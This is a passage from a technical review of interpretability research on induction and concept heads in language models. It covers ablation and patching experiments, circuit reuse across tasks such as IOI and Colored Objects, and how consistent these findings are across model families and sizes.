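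To show the role of attention, the study paired words that shared their last token and transplanted the layer 1 attention output from one word (the source) into the other. Transplanting it from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" pushed the model's later representation towards "poor". On average, the transplant closed 53% of the gap to the source word. The study had to leave out words such as "waxwing" that have no single-token version for comparison, although these are the words that the model most needs to assemble from pieces.

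If concept heads copy whole words assembled from several tokens, they should attend to each word's last token. Feucht and colleagues tested this by measuring attention from the token just before the word was due to repeat. They weighted each attention value by the length of the value vector, because heads often attend to tokens that add almost nothing to their output.

In Llama-2-7b, heads with higher concept copying scores tended to attend more to the end of the word (r = 0.44), while heads with higher token copying scores tended to attend more to the next token (r = 0.63). The correlations were significant in all four models, but some heads attended to both positions. For example, L11H2, the third-strongest token head in Llama-2-7b, also attended fairly strongly to word endings.

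### Removing one kind of head

Feucht and colleagues next mean-ablated the top heads in each ranking. They gave the model a numbered list of ten words and then a second list that stopped just before its tenth item. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of the first. In a nonsense version, the items were random tokens.

| Model | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
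|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Nonsense copying fails; translation and synonyms survive | Translation and synonyms suffer; nonsense copying survives |
| Llama-3-8b | Similar | Similar |
| OLMo-2-7b | Similar | Nonsense copying suffers too |
| Pythia-6.9b | Translation and synonyms suffer too | Translation and synonyms suffer much more than copying |

Llama-2-7b could still copy ordinary English words with either set of heads ablated. This is what we would expect if the model had two parallel routes for copying, because English words can take either route, while nonsense can take only the token route. If this explanation is right, English copying should collapse when both sets of heads are ablated together.

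The split between concept heads and token heads is only partly a matter of concept heads handling long words and token heads handling short ones. To test the effect of length, the researchers repeated some of the tasks in Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed length. Removing concept heads still hurt translation more than copying when every word was a single token, but the difference was smaller than with words of two or three tokens.

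The result for Pythia is less clear, and Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for it. They suggest that its two kinds of head may be partly fused because it trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. Some of OLMo's top concept heads have high token copying scores earlier in training, which would fit this suggestion, but the pattern is less clear in Pythia itself. Repeating the ablations on one of OLMo's saved early checkpoints would be a fairer test than comparing different models.

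The English result is also limited because an answer counted as correct if its first token was correct, so the model might have started a long word correctly and then gone wrong. To test longer outputs, Feucht and colleagues let the models write freely.

### Copying the meaning without the wording

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had previously copied exactly. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and "in many cases" became "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

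These examples are striking, but the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because doing so produced this effect without stopping the copying altogether. Some of the paraphrases were also inaccurate. For example, OLMo-2-7b changed a sentence about rereading one's own comments into one about rereading the poet's lines. Pythia-6.9b did much worse, and copied more faithfully when only 16 heads were removed.

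Free writing also suggests that the English result depends on the format. Without their top 32 token heads, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied no words when asked to reproduce a whole list of English words, while Llama-3-8b copied every word but dropped the numbers. In the scored task, the prompt already contained nine finished items, which probably helped the models continue.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that concept heads carry meaning separately from spelling. The researchers saved the output of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted this output while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Heads that copied the Spanish or Italian tokens could not easily have caused this.

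The heads' weights show a similar separation. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV matrices of the 80 top concept heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the sum to the model's vectors for single words:

L = Σ W_O W_V, summed over the 80 heads

They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing. The nearest word was correct in 80% of cases after this transformation, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The same sum over token heads worked better for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding". Either set of heads worked for making nouns plural, which makes sense because a plural changes both the meaning and the spelling.

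### From a person to the exact name

If a concept head copies only the information at the last token of a name, that information may identify whom the name refers to without including how the text spelled it. Morand and colleagues measured how much of the spelling the vector at the last token contains. They trained an additional input vector that prompts the model to write out the name from that vector.

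| What the model had to write | From the last token's vector alone | With the original text as well |
|---|---|---|
| Names | up to 65% exact | up to 93% exact |
| Three random tokens ending a word | 9% exact | up to 19% exact |

The vector at the end of a name often contains enough information to reproduce the name, but access to the text helps a lot. Many of the wrong answers were close in meaning to the right name. A name's frequency in training text mattered more than its number of tokens, so rare names should depend more on copying from the context. Even with access to the text, the method rarely recovered a sequence of three random tokens, which suggests that it relies on the model treating a name as a unit.

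*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between a person and the exact name in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The study used 100 famous names, half of them one token long and half two, in prompts such as "Here is a fact: Orwell is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name.

They then blocked attention to the name from all the surrounding words, but not from the position that produces the answer. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt types, it often gave a wrong name or no name at all. Restoring the surrounding words' attention to the name in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, brought back many of the exact answers.

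Identifying a person and reproducing the exact tokens of their name therefore seem to need partly different computations. The difference isn't limited to names made of several tokens, since "Orwell" is a single token in this model. But the experiment doesn't show that token and concept induction heads cause the difference, because it didn't isolate individual heads and its prompts don't repeat the words that precede the name.

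If the names in the indirect object identification (IOI) task had several tokens, the IOI circuit might need to choose only the first token of the correct name, and ordinary induction could supply the rest. This would be harder if both names began with the same token. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Marisol" into "Mar" and "isol", and "Marlene" into "Mar" and "lene". The usual logit difference would be zero at the first token, since both names start with "Mar". At the next step, induction heads that match only "Mar" would find both names, so the model would need some other signal to choose between "isol" and "lene".

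A concept head could provide that signal by attending to the end of the right name before the model writes "Mar". Removing the top concept heads and measuring the logit difference at the second token would test this. If the model still chose correctly, the signal would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from name movers that attend to the second token directly.

### Do models need so many induction heads?

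Concept heads can develop even when training does little to reward token-by-token copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters and left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token just before it had already appeared as a pair earlier in the text. This excluded about 32% of the tokens.

The model became much worse at verbatim copying. After 5,000 training steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Removing the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference (93.5%). One head reached an induction score above 0.8 during training, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model.

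Concept heads still developed, and the masking rule may help explain why. When "waxwing" returns after a new word, the pair formed by that word and "w" is new, so predicting "w" still counts toward the loss. The pairs "w ax" and "ax wing" have occurred before, so predicting "ax" and "wing" does not. Training therefore still rewards the model for predicting that the bird will come up again, but not for copying the rest of its name.

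Attention patterns alone would be misleading in this model. Of the ten heads with the highest induction scores, six lowered the logit of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, reduced the number of induction heads in the opposite way, by making copying easier. They added a dedicated copying head at the output, which assigns weights to earlier positions and adds up the weights for each token found there. The model's final prediction mixes this with its ordinary one:

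P(token) = (1 − λ) · P_ordinary(token) + λ · P_copy(token)

The model sets λ separately at each position, so it can copy "seven" after "lamp seven river lamp" and ignore the copying head when the next word is new. The two researchers trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and counted the attention heads with an induction score above 0.3. On a repeated random sequence totaling 128 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter models with a copying head had 4 heads above this threshold, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. A single strong head usually accounted for much of the remaining induction.

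The versions that could attend to the whole context also continued the repeated sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the distance between the copies grew. The number of induction heads fell in these versions and also in Şahin and colleagues' model, which copied badly, so it is a poor measure of how well a model copies.

Godey and Artzi conclude that the new head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. The counts fit this conclusion, but some of those heads may have been duplicates and others may have had separate functions, like the two heads in GPT-2 small that respond to matches of different lengths. Removing the heads one at a time and in groups would help to distinguish duplicates from heads with separate functions. Weaker induction heads that fall below the cutoff of 0.3 could also still be contributing.

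The new head probably still depends on previous-token heads to find the position to copy from. It also points to a single token at a time, so copying "waxwing" takes three steps. Godey and Artzi leave copying longer spans to future work.

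## Do the same heads do the same job in other tasks?

We would learn little about GPT-2 in general from the IOI circuit if the model used different heads for every task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the IOI circuit with the circuit for a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt lists three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks what color the pencil is. A worked example with other objects comes first so that the model answers with a color.

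GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. It always answered with one of the three listed colors, but chose the right one in only 49.6% of 1,000 prompts, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three. The same model preferred the right name on every IOI prompt, and it had all the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small.

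### How GPT-2 medium finds the color

Merullo and colleagues traced the Colored Objects circuit with path patching and found three steps:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token heads such as L6H4 and induction heads such as L9H3 attend to the first "pencil" or to the token after it.
2. At the end of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads (mainly L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15) attend to the second "pencil" and pass on what they read there.
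3. Mover heads attend to the listed colors and copy the one they attend to most.

As in IOI, the induction heads' usual copying doesn't help. The token after the first "pencil" is a comma, and "blue" comes before the noun, where neither kind of head attends. Their output can only help by indicating which object the question is about, or where it appeared. It remains unclear how the movers use this information to locate the color in front of the object.

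Accuracy depends on the content gatherers. When the researchers stopped them from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

To compare the circuits, Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. This gave 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of them (78%) appeared in both circuits. Of the other seven, three S-inhibition heads and one negative head mattered only for IOI, and three content gatherers mattered only for Colored Objects. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and the researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

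They also examined two tasks where they expected less overlap. One was naming a country's capital. The other was completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They report that 17% of the year circuit and 25% of the capital circuit overlap with IOI. But both circuits include many MLP layers, which the comparison between IOI and Colored Objects left out. Counting only attention heads gives a fairer comparison:

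| Task | Heads in its circuit | Also in the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | 28 | 25 |
| Country capitals | 7 | 4 |
| Later year | 9 | 3 |

Colored Objects still has much more in common with IOI, but the difference is smaller than the published percentages suggest.

The year task uses induction heads in yet another way. L7H2 and L9H9 attend from the second "17" to "32", as expected of induction heads. Copying "32" to the output would be wrong, but the later MLP layers need the number to favor larger ones. Both heads also contribute to IOI.

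### A head, a role or a connection

Two tasks can therefore share a head without sharing everything the head does. It helps to separate three claims:

| What the tasks share | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A head | The same head matters for both | Removing or patching it affects both |
| A role | A head does the same job in both, though it may be a different head | Attention and output follow the same rule |
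| A connection | One head affects another in the same way in both | Changing the first changes the second as predicted |

The 78% measures only how many heads are shared. There is also good evidence that the movers have the same role in both tasks, because L15H14 and L16H15 copy names in one and colors in the other. The induction heads attend by the same rule in both tasks, but their output goes to different heads and has the opposite effect on the movers. In IOI it steers them away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects it steers them towards the color of the repeated object.

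Overlap counts can mislead in newer models too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components common to all of them, 14 of which were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads. One of these (L4H10) mostly attended to the start of the text, so we probably can't learn much from it about how the model solves any of the tasks. Two tasks can also appear to share a head while using different features within it.

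*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) suggests keeping the facts in the prompt fixed and changing only the task, to test whether a head still responds to the same facts and whether its output still affects later components in the same way. The IOI and Colored Objects prompts differ in both content and task, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

### Activating the missing part of the circuit

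Some heads matter for IOI but not when GPT-2 medium answers questions about colors. The three S-inhibition heads, L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13, attend to the listed colors and to the answer in the worked example, but they don't single out the wrong colors. In IOI, they depend on a repeated name, but the list has no repeated color. Patching their output raised the logit difference by 1 to 3%, so their output is slightly harmful. The negative head, L19H1, attends mostly to the first token.

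Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors:

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change caused no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so 93.7% doesn't measure how well the model could do the task by itself.

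The result for the negative head, L19H1, is less informative. This head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers should help the model answer correctly even if the head isn't part of a larger circuit.

The S-inhibition heads provide a better test because they work mainly through the movers. If the connection from IOI also works for colors, making these heads attend to the wrong colors should make the movers attend less to those colors. The movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. L12H3 also directly lowers the scores of the colors it attends to, but not by enough to explain the improvement.

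This is stronger evidence than the 78% overlap, because the same heads could matter for both tasks but interact differently in each. The researchers used a connection known from IOI to correctly predict how changing one group of heads would affect another on different prompts. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colors would show how specific the effect is.

The result shows that the connection can work in both tasks, but not that the model normally uses it in both. Without intervention, GPT-2 medium does not benefit from it on Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about the question arrives too late. This is plausible, since the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

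Roles can also recur across tasks when the most influential heads differ. In a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the top ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as movers on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative head on both. This comparison covered only direct effects on the output, so it provides no evidence about the induction heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes a similar mixture in how models reuse words from a prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation selected different heads, but the selections repeatedly contained a component that worked across relation types.

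### Finding the next argument name in a docstring

An informal study, posted online without peer review, found a circuit in which induction is only an intermediate step. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, and was trained on English and Python code. The task is to continue a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. For example, if a function takes the arguments "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has described "load" and "size" on lines beginning with ":param", the model should write "files" after the next ":param".

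The model did this correctly about 75% of the time, but it could partly rely on counting lines. To rule that out, the researchers added extra arguments to the function's definition, so that the third line no longer called for the third argument. Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing. They then replaced individual names with random words and patched the resulting activations into the normal run, which led them to these steps:

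| Position | Head | Attends to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma after "size" in the definition | L1H4 | "size" | The comma's position carries "size" |
| "files" in the definition | L2H0 | That comma | "files" is marked as following "size" |
| Last ":param" | L1H4 | "size" in the docstring | "size" reaches the end of the prompt |
| Last ":param" | L3H0, L3H6 | "files" in the definition | The logit of "files" rises |

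The third step is ordinary induction. The current token is "param", and L1H4 attends to "size" because "size" followed the previous "param". The two heads in the last layer then use "size" as a query to find the place that comes after it in the definition. If the model copied "size" instead, it would describe "size" twice.

That last search resembles induction. Ordinary induction compares the current token, t_i, with t_{j−1}, the token before position j. If the previous "param" is at position k, the last-layer heads compare t_{k+1}, which another head has fetched, with t_{j−2}, skipping the comma at j−1. This search depends on which word was fetched, whereas in IOI the induction heads mainly supply a position.

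L1H4 also has two possible matches, since both "load" and "size" follow a "param". It attends more to the later one, apparently because of a signal from L0H4. L0H4 gives every available position roughly the same score, so its attention to the first token shrinks as the text gets longer, which indicates how far into the text a position is. Swapping L0H4's attention patterns between the two names reversed which match L1H4 attended to more, while swapping the names' position embeddings had little effect.

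With only eight heads left intact, the model chose the right name 42% of the time. With eleven, it reached 58%, slightly better than the full model. These eleven heads therefore seem to be enough for the task, although the test kept or replaced whole heads and didn't check each connection separately.

In the docstring circuit, a single head, L1H4, works roughly as a previous-token head at the comma and as an induction head at "param". The researchers checked this on short prompts in which the same token stood before and after three random words. When that token was "param", L1H4 attended to the word after the token's first occurrence. When it was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, it attended only to the start of the text. In a follow-up, the researchers sorted about 5 million rows of the head's attention patterns from 5,000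 prompts and found more behaviors that affect the model's performance.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much induction heads matter when a model learns from examples in its prompt. In one task, the model saw letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeated two letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if they didn't, and had to label a new one. The researchers ranked heads by prefix matching on random tokens, then mean-ablated the top ones. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same layers. With ten examples, accuracy changed as follows:

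| Change | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

The reported loss of up to about 32% is the drop of 31.6 percentage points in the first column, after removing about 10 of Llama's 1,024 heads. In InternLM2-20B, removing 1% of heads lowered performance by no more than 18.2 points on any of the abstract tasks.

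In the last row, the heads were kept but blocked from attending to tokens that had followed earlier labels, line breaks or colons. The large losses suggest that the heads are useful because of this attention pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads. A blocked head has to attend to other tokens and may then write misleading information, while a removed head contributes only its average output.

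The effect extended beyond artificial patterns. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit the model had gained from ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

These experiments show that the same heads matter for several tasks, but they don't trace a circuit. In one example with word pairs, L15H30, the highest-scoring head in Llama-3-8B, attended from the final colon to earlier labels, mostly to the correct one. Matching on the colon can't explain that preference, because every label follows a colon and the examples contained equal numbers of each label. The head must receive other information about which label fits the new item. To find the source of that information, researchers would have to patch the head's queries and keys. They would also have to patch later components to learn whether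 the head supplies the answer directly or sends information to other heads.

### Labels depend on the test

Crosbie and Shutova also selected heads by attention alone, without checking whether the heads copy. Their top 1% could therefore include negative heads, which attend to the same places on repeated text but lower the logit of the next token.

A head's output alone doesn't show how the head found the token it promotes. On repeated random tokens, Wang and colleagues found that most of GPT-2 small's name movers and backup name movers raise the logit of the correct next token. Such text contains hardly any names, so these heads can copy other tokens too, and "name mover" describes only their role in IOI. They may find the right token by induction, or they may respond to signals from earlier induction heads. Switching off L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9 on repeated text would help distinguish these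 possibilities, because name movers that depend on those heads should then contribute much less.

A head can also pass a test for a role that contributes little to its effect on a task. L0H5 in the docstring model attends like a duplicate-token head, but in this task it mostly converts each token's embedding into a form that later heads use. Forcing it to attend only to the current token reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1, whereas patching its output could change the difference by up to 1.1.

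The term "induction score" can refer to different measurements. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computed one from attention to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is where a duplicate-token head attends. The scores were low, although the task required induction. When the score measured attention to the token that should come next, it picked out 100 of 1,088 heads across several models, and about 13% of all heads changed label.

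## Do larger and newer models use induction heads in the same way?

A label such as L5H5 identifies a head only within one model, and if the same model is retrained, different heads can end up doing the same task. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters six times from different random seeds. All six versions learned to repeat a code word from earlier in the text, but mostly with different heads. The main heads were all in the first layer in one version and in the last three layers in the other five.

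Comparing models therefore requires looking for similarities other than the same heads, such as the same classes of head or the same connections between classes (for example, from induction heads to S-inhibition heads). The loosest standard is the same algorithm, which in the indirect-object task (IOI) means detecting the repeated name and avoiding it. A model could do that with duplicate-token heads alone, so finding the same algorithm wouldn't show that it uses induction heads.

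### The IOI circuit across sizes of Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the IOI task through the training of the Pythia models. They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and analyzed the circuit in those from 160 million to 2.8 billion. For each step of the circuit, they used path patching to measure how much of the effect came from the expected classes of head:

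share of a step = Σ |effect of heads in the expected classes| / Σ |effect of all heads|

| Heads expected to matter | What they should affect |
|---|---|
| Name movers and copy-suppression heads | The logits |
| S-inhibition heads | The name movers |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads | The S-inhibition heads |

The first share was above 70% and the other two were generally above 50%. All three stayed fairly steady from when the circuit formed until the end of training, even when individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, for example, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion.

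This is good evidence that Pythia models of different sizes solve the task in broadly the same way, but weaker evidence about induction heads, because the third share combines them with duplicate-token heads. Tigges and colleagues counted heads with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, after checking their attention patterns by eye. They found no duplicate-token heads in the Pythia-160M circuit, so induction heads must account for the whole share there. In the larger models, the figure doesn't show how much comes from each class.

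The test for copy suppression was also lenient. A head passed if McDougall and colleagues' ablation preserved more than 10% of the head's effect, but many ordinary heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small score above 50%. The Pythia heads that passed help with the task by lowering the logit of "John", like the suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin followed through training.

Larger models needed more components to reach at least 80% of their normal performance on IOI (correlation 0.72). Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads take on the same role as models grow. But all Pythia models share their training data and much of their design, so this study can't show whether a different model family would develop the same circuit.

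### The same task in three families of training

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied that question in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three models give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts.

Xu chose heads by where they attend, mean-ablated each class as a group, and measured how often the right name was still the most likely next token. The table shows the change in percentage points.

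| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

No class of head matters most in all three models, and removing the induction heads hardly matters in any of them. In the isolated circuit of GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing the induction heads cost about 63% of the logit difference. There are several reasons not to conclude that the larger models have stopped using induction heads for this task:

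- Accuracy can hide a large effect. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. For the induction heads, the table of results covers only accuracy.
- The groups were small. By the same cutoff, "Spectral Probe-Circuits" counts three induction heads in Pythia 1B and four in OLMoE.
- Xu replaced each head's output with its average over a batch of prompts. If these were the IOI prompts themselves, the average would still contain the signal that a name is a repeat.
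- The study didn't test duplicate-token heads, which might be enough to keep the right name in first place.

The experiment shows that these models can rank the right name first without those few heads. Path patching from the induction heads to the S-inhibition heads, measured by the logit difference, would show whether these models also have the connection found in GPT-2 small.

The result for previous-token heads in Pythia 1B is harder to explain away. In GPT-2 small, these heads help with IOI by providing the keys for induction heads. In Pythia 1B, removing them almost destroys performance, although removing the induction heads lowers it by only one point. The previous-token heads may pass information to induction heads that the cutoff missed, or they may help in some other way. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because removing these heads did not affect its accuracy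 at completing a range of years with a later year.

OLMoE's 26-point gain from removing the previous-token heads probably came mostly from making words other than the two names less likely, rather than from choosing better between the names. OLMoE already ranked the right name above the wrong one on almost every prompt, so nearly all its errors were other words.

As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Some effects in the table are clearly larger than this baseline, such as those of the S-inhibition heads in Pythia (−33, compared with an average of −4.4 for the random sets) and the name movers in OLMoE (−18, compared with −0.5). The evidence for OLMo's name movers is weak, because their effect is −17, compared with −9.6 for the random sets, and the random sets vary by almost 9 points.

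### Can both studies be right?

Xu concludes that the method for finding a circuit carries over to other models but the circuit itself does not. Tigges and colleagues found the same algorithm across a range of model sizes, including 1 billion parameters. These results are compatible because Tigges and colleagues tested whether the expected classes of heads account for most of the effect at each step, while Xu tested whether the model fails without them.

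A model with backup heads, such as GPT-2 small, can pass the first test and fail the second, because the backups take over when its name movers are missing. Pythia 1B shows a similar dependence between classes of heads. Removing its name movers slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy to 37.6% and changed the logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47.

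Heads with the same label may also work differently. Xu identified S-inhibition heads by their attention from the end of the prompt to the subject, and describes those in OLMo as lowering the subject's logit. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. A head that lowered the subject's logit directly would pass the same attention test, so the label doesn't establish that OLMo's S-inhibition heads act through name movers as those in GPT-2 small do.

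Findings about GPT-2 small also appear to conflict, possibly because the papers tested different models. Xu writes that GPT-2 small doesn't solve IOI, because it favored the right name on just 57% of prompts, compared with 99.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues. The "GPT-2 124M" in the method paper is a reproduction trained on different web text. If the companion paper used the same model, its result isn't evidence about the one OpenAI released.

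Induction heads themselves seem to recur across models. Xu reports that removing a group of three to six heads disrupted induction in every model tested. In the GPT-2 reproduction, removing six heads lowered accuracy on random-token induction from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%. Three of the six were previous-token heads, and removing any one of those three lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The same five induction heads also remained when training continued on a different web text dataset.

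However, the claim about "every model" relies on a loose sense of "induction". It includes the 51-million-parameter model and its code words, and one version of that model did the task with four first-layer heads. Those heads can't be using the standard mechanism, which needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer to provide their keys.

### What changes when heads share keys and values?

Many newer models use grouped-query attention to save memory. Each head computes its own queries but shares one set of keys and values with several other heads, instead of computing its own as in standard attention. Damage to that shared set therefore affects the whole group.

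*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values, concentrates circuits into fewer heads. The study compared Pythia, which has standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which has grouped-query attention. It removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%.

| Model | Heads removed: IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
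|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The factual-recall column uses facts that every model in the family knows. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text gives eight removals instead of one.)

The difference between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families is large, especially for induction, but removing a "head" may not be the same intervention in both. If removing one in Qwen2.5 zeroes a shared set of values, it affects six or seven heads at once, while in Pythia it affects only one.

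In the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall is in the first layer. Removing all the attention heads in that layer lowers factual accuracy by more than 90%. A component that matters for two such different tasks may simply help the model process its input, as the first MLP layer does in GPT-2 small. Xu similarly found that removing any five first-layer heads in OLMo badly damaged the model's ability to continue sequences such as the days of the week.

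Venkatesh checked the effect by removing heads from other layers, which did no harm. A more informative control would be to remove the same first-layer values and test the model on ordinary text. If the model also fails on ordinary text, the experiment has found a bottleneck in the network, not a compact IOI circuit.

The IOI figures for Pythia also start from very low baseline logit differences, 0.29 to 0.55 across the three models, whereas Pythia 1B reached 4.00 on Xu's prompts. Pythia-160M failed the induction test altogether, although Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its IOI circuit. The choice of prompts evidently has a large effect on these results.

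Grouped-query attention is a plausible reason for the concentration, since a shared set of values creates a single point of failure. But Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Comparing two models that differ only in their attention would settle the question.

### Induction inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers have studied induction in a commercial model using attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Earlier graphs treated the attention pattern as fixed, so they could show that the model copied a word but not why it attended to that word.

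Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which turns an attention score into a sum over pairs of features:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) · f_b(j) · v_aᵀ W_QK v_b

Here f_a(i) is how active feature a is at position i, and v_a is the feature's direction. The full sum also has bias and error terms. A large term means that a feature at the current position and a feature at the attended position together increase the head's attention to the attended position.

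One of their prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows three steps:

1. At "Sally", previous-token heads attend to "Aunt" and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", induction heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.
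3. The heads copy "Sally", which activates features that promote it as the next word.

This is the two-head mechanism from the small models, except that the match depends on meaning as well as the exact token. The previous-token heads also find "Aunt" partly by meaning, because they pair first names with the titles that precede them. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

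To test the second step, they weakened the features for an aunt's or uncle's name only in the keys of 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Other heads apparently compensate when some stop attending to "Sally", which is another reason to be careful with experiments that remove only three or four heads.

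*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads throughout the layers of the same model. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle". One head responds to rhyme. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. The loose matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit copies just as it does in a literal induction head.

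Tests on random tokens can't reveal this kind of matching, because random tokens aren't rhymes or translations of one another. A head that scores poorly on these tests could still do induction in ordinary text. Feucht and colleagues found related heads in 7-billion-parameter models, called concept heads, that copy a word's meaning without its exact tokens.

The Aunt Sally example shows earlier heads feeding induction heads inside a production model. The induction heads copy the answer itself, so the example doesn't show them feeding a further search, as they do in IOI. The closest example of that in Luger and colleagues involves another kind of head. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from the word "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writes features for Zambia at "a". Whether a later head attends to "a" depends on those features.

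All of these models are far from the current frontier. Pythia dates from 2023, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and the versions of OLMo, OLMoE and Qwen2.5 in these studies date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the small, fast model in its range, and several generations have followed it. Crosbie and Shutova ablated induction heads in models with up to 20 billion parameters, but they didn't trace where the heads' output goes.

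Researchers could address this gap by building an attribution graph for an ordinary IOI prompt. At the final "to", the pairs of features with the largest scores would show what draws attention to "Mary" and away from "John". If those pairs included features marking "John" as a repeat, tracing these features back to the second "John" would show whether induction heads had written them.
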